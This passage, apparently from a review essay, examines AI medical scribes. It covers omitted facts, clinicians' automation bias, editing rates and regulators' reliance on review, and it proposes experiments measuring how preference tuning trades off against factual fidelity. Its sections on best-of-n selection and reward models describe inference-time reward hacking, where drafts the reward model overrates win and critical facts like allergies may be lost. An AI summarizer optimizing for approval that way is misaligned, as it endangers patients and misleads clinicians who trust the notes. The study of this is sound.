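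Scribes also can't record information that the audio doesn't capture. Fox and colleagues cite a study of simulated medication histories in which adding video to the audio removed almost all the omissions. They also cite an evaluation at a British hospital trust in which accuracy depended more on the clinical setting than on which of four products the staff used.

The missing diagnoses seem to result from how scribe A formats its notes, since both of its templates had the problem. Clinicians' preferences may have influenced the templates, but a doctor can easily notice that their own diagnosis is missing, so ratings should discourage this error. Urgent warnings recorded as routine follow-up fit the argument against preference tuning better, because the note still reads well and the doctor who signs it already knows what the patient was told. But there were only ten such findings, from four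 consultations.

### Satisfied doctors and audited errors

Researchers have studied doctors' satisfaction with scribes far more often than the accuracy of the notes. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a scoping review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 52 studies published between 2023 and 2026, only four of them randomized trials. Clinicians were consistently satisfied. Few studies formally audited accuracy, and those that did found substantial error rates, including recurring omissions. Studies of scribes in routine use almost never graded how harmful the errors could be.

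The reviewers also proposed the REDI-ADS checklist, with nine domains in two tiers. Before deployment, developers and researchers should test the scribe under controlled conditions and define the types of error they will count. Health systems should then show that the scribe fits safely into clinical work, that patients give clear consent, and that someone monitors long-term safety. Agreed types of error would make audits easier to compare. Fox and colleagues' experiment suggests that auditors should also publish their instructions to reviewers, because two teams could use the same types and still report very different error rates.

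Yesil concludes that health systems should stop treating satisfaction as proof of accuracy. That is fair, but it does not mean that accuracy falls as satisfaction rises. Doctors could be satisfied with a scribe that makes errors because it makes fewer than they do, or because they care more about the time it saves. Researchers would have to measure satisfaction and errors for the same notes to learn how the two are related, and most of the studies measured only one.

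Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, points out that both scribes in Lukac and colleagues' randomized trial continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies. But the researchers learned about errors by surveying the physicians rather than auditing notes, so the trial couldn't detect errors the physicians had overlooked.

Non-research reports are less systematic but point to the same kinds of error. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes findings by Healthwatch England, a public body that represents patients. Twenty-seven scribes were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device.

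Doctors' comments are another possible source of warnings. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* examined comments on Abridge's scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, from June 2024 to October 2025. The study's 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 visits but commented on only 467 of them, or 0.93%. Only 55 doctors commented, and one wrote 151 of the comments, nearly a third of the total.

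After the researchers removed comments that had nothing to do with safety, 390 remained. Medication errors were the largest group, at 18.5%, and included wrong names and doses and unclear instructions for tapering a drug. Another 15.1% concerned poorly documented discussions, such as those about the risks and benefits of surgery. Sleep medicine accounted for 17.2% of the comments, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often. A vendor that used these comments to improve its scribe could fix that doctor's problems before more dangerous ones that nobody had reported.

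The UC Davis pilot suggests that voluntary comments miss many errors. When a survey asked doctors there about specific types of error, they reported at least one in 32% of drafts. The hospitals and time periods differ, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the San Francisco rate, but the gap is too large to treat the lack of a comment as a sign that a note was accurate. The San Francisco researchers note that physicians may correct an error without reporting it. A vendor that counted every visit without a comment as a success would include more than 99% of the San Francisco visits, including any in which the doctor had to restore a missing allergy.

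## Does the clinician who signs catch what is missing?

Hospitals rely on the clinician who signs a draft to correct the errors that audits keep finding. Clinicians correct many of them, but it is much less clear how many important omissions remain in the signed note. Most studies measured how much clinicians changed the drafts rather than what they missed. In the most direct experiment, which used AI-drafted messages to patients instead of notes, physicians failed to fix about two-thirds of the flawed drafts.

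### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Much of the early research comes from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one such experiment with 80 students. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events, and these students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

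The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. At six other events, the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall than those without it (88.7 against 83.7).

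The students knew the aid missed some events. They estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes is apparently not enough to make people check it.

In Skitka's terms, an omission error is a failure to act when the aid gives no alert, and a commission error is following a wrong recommendation. An omission in a summary, by contrast, is a fact missing from the text, but it can lead to an omission error. If a scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy and the doctor signs without adding it, the doctor has made the same kind of mistake as a student who ignored a gauge because the aid gave no alert. A doctor who signs a note with an invented blood pressure has made a commission error.

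Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes their account that automation bias comes from how people divide their attention, and that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. This would make even a conscientious doctor's review worse in a busy clinic than in a quiet study. A 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues found that users of clinical decision-support software can also rely on it too much and adopt wrong judgments. In one study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases.

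People also defer more to outputs that are harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Clinicians are therefore likely to be especially prone to automation bias with chart summaries, because they can't check these against their memory of the visit.

### Trials with language models

In a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, they scored about 23 points lower on those. All the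 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that suggests it is. Their decisions were less accurate with incorrect AI support than with no AI, though correct support improved their decisions greatly.

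Experience seems to protect clinicians only partly from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small randomized simulation of breast imaging, radiology residents with more training were also much less susceptible.

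Other results are more favorable to AI assistance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which clinicians using a language model outperformed clinicians working alone on several diagnostic measures, though the effects varied widely. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. The evidence seems weaker to me, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

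All these experiments concern advice about a diagnosis or a decision. A summary makes no explicit recommendation, so a reader may not think of it as something to agree or disagree with. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that fluent text worsens automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it found tested this directly.

### Planted errors in messages to patients

Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit each of 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Fourteen drafts were sound. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes the errors in the other four. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth discussed stomach viruses when a child's symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening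 complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the problems in four flawed drafts. For each draft, at least 13 physicians missed the problem, and between 35% and 45% sent the draft unedited. Only five noticed the missing warning about ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four drafts. Afterward, 90% of the physicians said they found the drafts trustworthy, and 75% thought them safe to use.

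Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. But with only four flawed drafts, that comparison depends heavily on which messages the researchers chose. The physicians could also read the patient's message, so they could notice a missing warning by thinking about what the symptoms might mean. To notice that a scribe has left out an allergy, a doctor has to remember that the patient mentioned it or go back to the recording, because medical knowledge alone won't reveal it.

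The experiment also had no comparison group of physicians who wrote replies from scratch. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft, so automation bias may explain only part of the result.

The researchers suspect that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were sound. If so, doctors might check a better scribe less carefully and lose some of the improvement, though not necessarily all of it. Suppose a scribe makes 20 omissions and doctors catch half, leaving ten in the signed notes. If an update cuts the scribe's omissions to ten, the signed notes will have no more omissions than before, even if doctors stop checking.

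### Edited hospital summaries at NYU

The closest evidence on summaries comes from NYU Langone Health. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) used 100 hospital stays of four to eight days, each with one summary written by physicians and one by an AI tool in the hospital's record system. Ten resident physicians spent ten minutes reading a patient's record, then had three minutes to improve each summary without being told who had written it. They aimed to make it complete, concise, cohesive and free of made-up or mistaken statements.

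| Average per summary | AI draft | Physician's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Length before editing (words) | 282 | 226 |
| Length after editing (words) | 237 | 207 |
| Share of text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

Eight hospitalists then compared the edited versions, again without knowing who wrote them. In 200 comparisons, they judged that the physician's version had fewer made-up or mistaken statements 26.0% of the time and that the AI's version had fewer 9.5% of the time. They saw no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and they attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

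They rated the edited AI summaries as more complete, by an average of 3 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The NYU study suggests that false statements can survive editing, but gives no sign that omissions survive more often in AI drafts. However, the completeness rating was a broad judgment of how thoroughly the summary covered the patient's arrival, treatment and condition at discharge, so a summary could score well and still leave out an allergy. The hospitalists also had only ten minutes with each record.

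The cause of the extra errors is also uncertain. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one possible explanation among several, including the prompt and the design of the study. The residents could perhaps guess which drafts were the AI's, but polished writing may have reassured them more than any belief about who wrote it. The AI drafts may also have contained more errors to begin with. The researchers did not count errors before editing, so the share that the residents caught is unknown. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which, unlike newer models, could not take in a whole record. It therefore had to summarize summaries, which often scrambled the order of events.

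### What editing rates show

Vendors can easily measure how much clinicians edit the notes. In the University of California, Davis, pilot, the vendor supplied this figure for 960 notes. The median note had 9.0% of its words changed, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a pilot of Abridge's scribe in Hawaii. Clinicians there said that 21.1% of 494 notes needed no editing and that 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text.

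A clinician may read a note and still leave it unedited. The Davis physicians reported no errors in about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed, so they could have left 15% untouched without neglecting anything. But the pilot did not match edits with reported errors note by note, so we can't tell whether the untouched drafts were the error-free ones. In Hawaii, the clinicians' own review also served as the safety check, so a note with an omission they overlooked would have counted as safe.

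The percentage of words changed is also a poor measure of what clinicians fixed. Adding "penicillin allergy" to a 450-word note changes less than half a percent of its words, while deleting a paragraph about parking could change ten percent and make no difference to the patient's care.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from two commercial AI scribes with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and sorted the changes into 713 groups. Many concerned clinical facts, with tests, procedures and orders appearing in 40.0% of the groups, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Clinicians added doses, corrected drug names and removed symptoms that the patient did not currently have.

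Only 29 groups, or 4.1%, changed how certain the text was, as when a clinician turned "due to" into "likely due to". Clinicians restore some hedges, but the study can't show what share. The researchers did not compare the notes with the consultations, so they could not detect omitted hedges or facts that the clinician had also missed. They also chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so clinicians appear to edit more than they would across all notes.

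Correction habits vary as much in Britain. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of family doctors, 41% of the 141 who used these tools said they corrected nearly every document, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Clinicians also don't automatically accept AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients' messages.

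Clinician review can work well when errors are visible. *For the record* cites research in which review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, which alerts the reader, but a missing sentence may go unnoticed. Checking also takes time. In simulations that *For the record* describes, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

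### Warnings, source links and forced checks

Flight-simulator research reviewed in *Check the box!* gives some support for warning clinicians that drafts contain errors. People who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who weren't. Making people responsible for their overall performance also helped, but adding a second crew member did not. However, flawed advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their 20 hours of training. Small and colleagues write that researchers don't yet know whether disclaimers, or having clinicians formally confirm that they reviewed a draft, improve documentation.

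Explanations have not reliably solved the problem either. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations.

NYU responded to its study by linking every fact in an AI summary to the note it came from. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the health system also plans a randomized trial of the tool's effects on note quality and charting time. Links should make hallucinations quicker to catch, because a false statement will have no source or a source that doesn't support it. They help much less with omissions. In the smooth note about the cough and fever, the omitted penicillin allergy would have no link.

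A tool that reveals omissions has to start from the source and look for each fact in the summary. Bedi and colleagues' highlighting software does this, and it helped clinicians find somewhat more omissions. Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact check also works this way. Its more sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and 6.2% of the complete notes.

A checker with those rates would help, though less than one might hope. Suppose 180 of 1,000 notes have an important omission, about the rate the Davis physicians reported. The checker would correctly flag 66 of them and raise 51 false alarms. If doctors fixed every correctly flagged note and caught a third of the other omissions themselves, 76 notes would still have an omission after signing, compared with 120 without the checker. But if doctors assumed unflagged notes were complete and stopped checking them, 114 would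 still have an omission. The students in Skitka's experiment made much the same mistake when their aid gave no alert. These estimates are also optimistic, because the thresholds that Fox and colleagues set on their test notes did not carry over to real vendors' notes.

A forced check could require the doctor to answer questions about specific facts before signing, such as "Did the patient report any new allergies?" The questions would give the doctor something definite to recall, but they would also add a step to every visit, and doctors might soon start clicking through them. None of the studies described here tested such questions with AI-drafted notes.

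### How regulators rely on review

Regulators in the United States and England still depend on the clinician's review. A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from the FDA's device rules. One condition is that professionals can review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. NHS England's 2025 guidance on scribes expects clinicians to review and correct the output before using it. The guidance also suggests that generative summarization is likely to make a scribe a medical device, which would bring it under the MHRA, the British device regulator. Yet Healthwatch England found that none of the 27 scribes in use was regulated as a medical device, so clinicians who use them have to make many of the checks that a regulator might otherwise have made.

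### When an unedited draft counts as approval

An omission that a doctor misses can also affect future notes. Suppose the doctor signs the smooth note about the cough and fever without changing it. The vendor's log then shows a draft, no edits and a signature, whether the doctor checked the note carefully or didn't read it. If the vendor counts this as approval and trains on it, the note without the allergy becomes a positive example.

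This doesn't automatically teach the model to omit allergies. As long as doctors sometimes notice the gap and nothing else differs, drafts that include the allergy will go through unedited more often. The trouble starts when complete drafts attract more edits for other reasons. Suppose doctors trim or reword 50% of longer drafts that include the allergy, but only 20% of shorter ones that don't. These numbers are invented. The share that the vendor would count as approved then depends on how often doctors notice that the allergy is missing:

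| Doctors notice the missing allergy | Short draft without the allergy approved | Longer draft with the allergy approved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 60% | 50% |
| 50% of the time | 40% | 50% |
| 75% of the time | 20% | 50% |

The signal favors the incomplete draft whenever doctors notice the omission less than 37.5% of the time. In the experiment with messages to patients, doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, but that rate may not apply to notes. If doctors edited both kinds of draft equally often for other reasons, the signal would favor the complete draft as long as they noticed the omission at least some of the time.

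A vendor could instead treat the edited note as better than the original draft. The model would then learn something useful from every restored allergy, but it would also learn from every cut. The NYU residents removed about twice as many characters from the AI drafts as they added, although they had been told to be concise and had only three minutes. A model trained on such edits might learn mainly to write shorter notes.

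The vendor accounts from Abridge, Nabla and Heidi discussed earlier do not describe training a scribe on unedited drafts, though Abridge's interest in edits as a modeling signal comes close. The Davis team uses the vendor's editing figures as a secondary indicator of quality. It plans to watch for a rise in unedited notes as well as heavily edited ones, because more unedited notes could mean that physicians have become less vigilant. After the New York system refined the prompts behind its message drafts, use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20%. The increase could mean that the drafts had become more complete, or only that they were easier to send.

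Errors can also spread without any training, because AI tools summarize records that already contain AI-written notes. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added synthetic AI content to older hospital records, including possible diagnoses that the records did not support, and then had language models summarize them. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and found that an unsupported diagnosis had carried over in ten, always still worded as a possibility. Missing facts are harder to notice as they spread. If a patient's penicillin allergy never entered the record, a later summary can leave it out and still be faithful to that record.

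## How to measure the trade-off between preference and fidelity

Researchers could test the trade-off directly by tuning a summarizer on clinicians' choices by increasing amounts and counting the facts that remain in its summaries at each step. The tools for this already exist, though some miss many omissions.

### Why one score is not enough

Any averaged score has the same weakness as a PDQI-9 total. If an update raises a note's readability from 4.0 to 4.6 out of five and lowers its completeness from 4.0 to 3.6, the average rises from 4.0 to 4.1, so the update looks like an improvement.

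An overall rating is even harder to interpret, because nobody knows how the rater weighed one quality against another. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians gave higher overall ratings to clinician-written summaries than to AI summaries (7.39 vs. 7.00 out of 10), although the AI summaries were less likely to omit important information. A developer who saw only the overall ratings might have made the AI write more like the clinicians and therefore omit important information more often.

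Which summary is preferred can also depend on the question asked. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, an LLM judge had no clear favorite on overall quality. It preferred Med42, a medically specialized model, for omitting fewer supported facts, but preferred Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, by 159 to 21 for adding fewer supported facts that the physician had left out. Among admissions where the judge gave a clear verdict on both omissions and additions, it preferred a different model for each in 75.6%.

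That figure should be read cautiously because no clinician made these judgments and the analysis was exploratory. Med42's summaries also contained more facts in total (11,900 against 10,417), and a summary with more facts tends to omit less and add more. Given each model's lead on one question, about 63% of the verdicts would have reversed even if the two questions were unrelated. Still, the near-tie on overall quality hid two large differences in opposite directions.

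### A design that can show the trade-off

Comparing two finished products cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning, because they may also differ in speech recognition, templates and underlying model. A better experiment would start with one model and a fixed set of consultations or records, and change only how strongly clinicians' preferences influence the output. At each strength, the researchers would measure four things separately:

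- **Blinded win rate:** how often clinicians prefer the tuned summary to one from the starting model, without knowing which is which.
- **Severity-weighted fact recall:** the share of the source's facts that the summary keeps, with important facts counting for more.
- **Unsupported claims:** the number of statements per summary that the source does not support.
- **Uncertainty retention:** the share of the source's hedged statements that the summary keeps at the same level of certainty.

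They would then plot the last three against the win rate. Reviewers should follow the same written instructions at every tuning strength, because changing the review standard can alter error rates more than changing the model does.

Some studies already collect part of the data needed to measure this trade-off. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians compared AI and physician summaries of 99 visits without knowing which were which. They rated accuracy, completeness and clinical utility, and gave an overall preference. But the study did not compare AI summaries produced with different strengths of preference tuning.

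The win rate should be based on clinicians' choices between the two summaries, shown in random order. LLM judges are cheaper, but the order can sway them. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four LLM judges by swapping the order of two article summaries. When ties were not allowed, GPT-5-mini reversed its preference in 42% to 46% of pairs, and the most consistent judge did so in 21% to 26%.

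The experiment could also show how much seeing the source helps raters. One group of clinicians would see only the two summaries, as a busy user might, and another would also see the transcript or record. If the second group liked the tuned summaries less, the first group probably overlooked something.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

Training a separate model at each strength takes a lot of compute, and results can vary between training runs that use the same settings. Best-of-*n* selection takes less compute because it doesn't require retraining the summarizer. The starting model writes *n* drafts from the same source, a reward model trained on clinicians' choices scores them, and the researchers keep the draft with the highest score. Preference has no influence when *n* = 1, and its influence grows with *n*. The researchers can generate one pool of 64 drafts per source and draw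 random subsets from it to test every smaller *n*.

The usual formula for how far this moves the output from the starting model is:

> divergence = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The logarithm is natural, and the divergence is the same Kullback-Leibler measure used in the penalty for preference training. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula gives an upper limit, not the exact value. They also proved that the selected draft beats a fresh draft from the starting model at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, if the reward model scores both drafts. This is because the fresh draft has a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of being the best of *n* + 1 drafts from the same model, and otherwise the selected draft wins.

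| Drafts (*n*) | Divergence, at most | Win rate by the reward model, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 89% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

The formula can badly overstate the divergence if the model has few possible outputs. Suppose it can write only the smooth note or the complete note about the cough and fever, each half the time, and the reward model scores the smooth one higher. With four drafts, the smooth note is selected unless all four are complete, which is 94% of the time. The formula gives a divergence of 0.64, but the true value is 0.46 and cannot exceed 0.69 however many drafts the model writes. For real notes the formula is usually close, because a model is very unlikely to write the same few hundred words twice.

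Clinicians' own win rate will normally be lower than the limits in the table, because clinicians disagree with one another and with the reward model. As *n* grows, selection increasingly favors drafts that the reward model overrates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to an auction in which the winner is often whoever overestimated the item's value most. If critical facts disappear at *n* = 64, the cause could be the reward model's mistakes rather than clinicians' preferences. To separate these causes, clinicians could pick the best of four drafts themselves for some of the sources.

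Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways in which true quality can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that earlier research commonly found a rise followed by a fall. A vendor that tested only *n* = 1 and *n* = 4 might therefore see fact recall improve and miss a later decline. The experiment should test several values of *n*, including some larger than the vendor intends to use.

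Best-of-*n* selection approximates ideal preference training, but real training can also introduce behaviors that were absent from the starting model's drafts. Researchers would therefore need to confirm the result with a few trained models, preferably with several runs at each setting.

### Two invented curves

In this invented example, the starting model writes short and long drafts equally often. Short drafts keep 80% of the critical facts and average 0.2 unsupported claims, while long drafts keep 96% and average 1.0. Clinicians choose their favored length 70% of the time and have no preference between two drafts of the same length. The reward model always ranks the favored length higher.

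| Drafts (*n*) | Clinicians' win rate | Critical facts kept if they favor short drafts | Unsupported claims | Critical facts kept if they favor long drafts | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 55% | 84% | 0.40 | 92% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 59% | 81% | 0.25 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 8 | 60% | 80% | 0.20 | 96% | 1.00 |

With *n* = 2, for example, there is a 75% chance that at least one draft is short. If clinicians favor short drafts, the selected notes keep 84% of the critical facts (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 96%).

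In the first case, the vendor loses eight percentage points of critical-fact recall and gains ten points of win rate, so a plot of recall against win rate slopes down. In the second, tuning improves both, as defenders of clinician preference would predict, and the plot slopes up. The win rates are identical in the two cases, so a vendor that measured only win rate could not tell which case it was in.

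But in the second case, unsupported claims rise from 0.60 to 1.00 per note, which a plot of fact recall alone would not show. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the claims are, since an invented blood pressure is usually more dangerous than an invented occupation.

### Separating preference from length

Length explains the whole effect in this example. In a real experiment, researchers would want to know whether tuning removes critical facts only by shortening notes, or whether tuned notes also omit more critical facts than untuned notes of the same length.

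Evaluators could test whether brevity explains the lost facts by asking the untuned model for summaries of several lengths and measuring fact recall at each. If a tuned summary of 150 words keeps fewer critical facts than an untuned one of the same length, brevity alone cannot explain the loss. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, for example, researchers controlled length by giving a model a target word count and telling it to add supporting detail rather than repeat the main points.

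Boll and colleagues have already measured something like an untuned length curve, using heart-failure prediction instead of fact recall. Going from the longest kind of summary to the shortest lowered the AUROC from 0.926 to 0.917 for DeepSeek-R1, but from 0.929 to 0.873 for Phi-4. The curve therefore depends on the model, so one model's curve can't serve as the baseline for another.

The comparison without length control also matters, because if clinicians' preferences make notes shorter and the shorter notes omit allergies, patients face the same risk whatever the mechanism. The length-controlled comparison mainly helps the vendor choose a remedy. If length is the only problem, a longer template might fix it. Otherwise, the vendor would have to change what the reward model rewards.

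### Scoring a summary fact by fact

Measuring fact recall requires a list of facts the summary should contain, and a physician's own summary is a poor source for that list. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* reports that the earlier notes supported only 18.8% of the facts in physicians' discharge summaries, compared with 65.4% and 63.5% of the facts in the two models' summaries. The physicians' unsupported facts may still be correct, since they could have come from conversations, laboratory systems or decisions on the day of discharge. But a model that reproduced every supported fact would still miss more than four-fifths of the facts in the physicians' summaries.

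A better answer key starts from the source. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, developed an early method for doing this in medical summaries. They applied it to the part of a visit note that records the patient's symptoms and history. GPT-4 carried out each step:

1. List the separate facts in the conversation between doctor and patient.
2. Check each fact against the summary and mark it as present or omitted. A fact counts as omitted even if only part of it is missing, such as "severe" in "severe pain".
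3. List up to ten possible diagnoses, using the conversation and not the summary.
4. Grade each fact as critical, important or other, with penalties of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 for omitting it.
5. Group the facts that support or count against each diagnosis for the same underlying reason. Each fact in a group of two gets a uniqueness score of 1/2, and a fact on its own gets 1.
6. Take the higher of the importance penalty and the uniqueness score for each omitted fact, then add up the results.

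The uniqueness score protects facts that look trivial but point to an unlikely diagnosis. In an example from Schumacher and colleagues, the fact that a patient ate iceberg lettuce could be the only clue to a *Listeria* infection. Leaving out one of several signs of inflammation matters less, because the others still indicate inflammation.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 summarized the history of a 49-year-old woman with fatigue and dizziness. The summary received a penalty of 1 for omitting her low hemoglobin, which could explain her fatigue, 0.5 for omitting her slightly reduced heart function, and 0.1 for each of three less important omissions, including a trip to Vermont. The total penalty was 1.8.

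Three doctors checked 330 of the method's judgments about individual facts. They agreed with it 80.0% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% on its importance. For some of the questions, the researchers showed the doctors the model's answers and asked them to correct any mistakes, which may have raised the agreement. For GPT-4's summaries, the omission scores did not correlate significantly with ROUGE or BERTScore, two common measures of how closely a text matches a reference.

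The average penalty per omission can also show how important the omitted facts are, regardless of how many there are. It was about 0.65 for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 averaged 3.72 omissions per summary and GPT-3.5 averaged 5.61. In a tuning experiment, the average penalty would fall if tuning mostly removed trivia and rise if it removed allergies and diagnoses.

Dividing the weight of the facts kept by the weight of all the facts turns the penalties into severity-weighted recall. The consultation about the cough and fever had ten clinical facts, and one reasonable grading (using only the importance penalties) would be:

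| Grade | Facts | Kept by the smooth note |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (1) | Penicillin allergy; possible pneumonia; doxycycline; emergency instructions | Doxycycline |
| Important (0.5) | Cough and fever; crackles; chest X-ray; bronchitis not excluded; call if still feverish after three days | Cough and fever; crackles; chest X-ray |
| Other (0.1) | Age and sex | Age and sex |

The ten facts have a total weight of 6.6. The smooth note keeps half the facts but only 2.6 of the weight, so its weighted recall is 39%. Restoring the allergy would raise weighted recall to 55%, while restoring "bronchitis not excluded" would raise it only to 47%. Here the change from "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" counts as an omission. In the full experiment it should count under uncertainty retention instead, so that researchers can tell a missing diagnosis from an overconfident one.

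### Why an ordinary AI judge misses omissions

Asking a language model whether anything important is missing would be simpler. Fox and colleagues tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* with 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. Their main evaluation used 495 of the pairs. The flawed note omitted a fact in 293 of these and contained something added or altered in the other 202.

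Facts were hard to remove cleanly. About a third of the facts in the complete notes appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the failed attempts, the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

The eight judge designs varied in three ways: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the researchers asked it once or eight times. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note lower, and guessing would give 0.50. It was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

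Even these figures overstate how well the judges would perform in a hospital, which has no complete copy of the note for comparison. On single notes, the two yes-or-no designs that asked about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. Rewording the prompt and optimizing it with software did not solve the problem. The problem is also not limited to visit notes. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), LLM judges had to separate complete from incomplete answers by medical chatbots. On one of the two sets of answers, the best judge achieved an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.50 is chance.

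Two methods worked better, and both made the model list the transcript's facts before looking for them in the note. In the first, separate calls extract the facts, grade their severity and check the note for each one, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second runs the whole procedure in a single call and gives the model room to reason.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Notes with a critical omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
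|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| Single restructured call | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

The single call costs about five cents a note, and the separate checks cost about 45 cents. The separate checks show which fact is missing, so they are more useful to a researcher who wants to know what tuning removed.

When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, they got about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a verdict on each fact. Averaging these verdicts lost much of the information, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. At the same rate of false alarms (2.1%, on a smaller set of notes), a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

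### What still escapes

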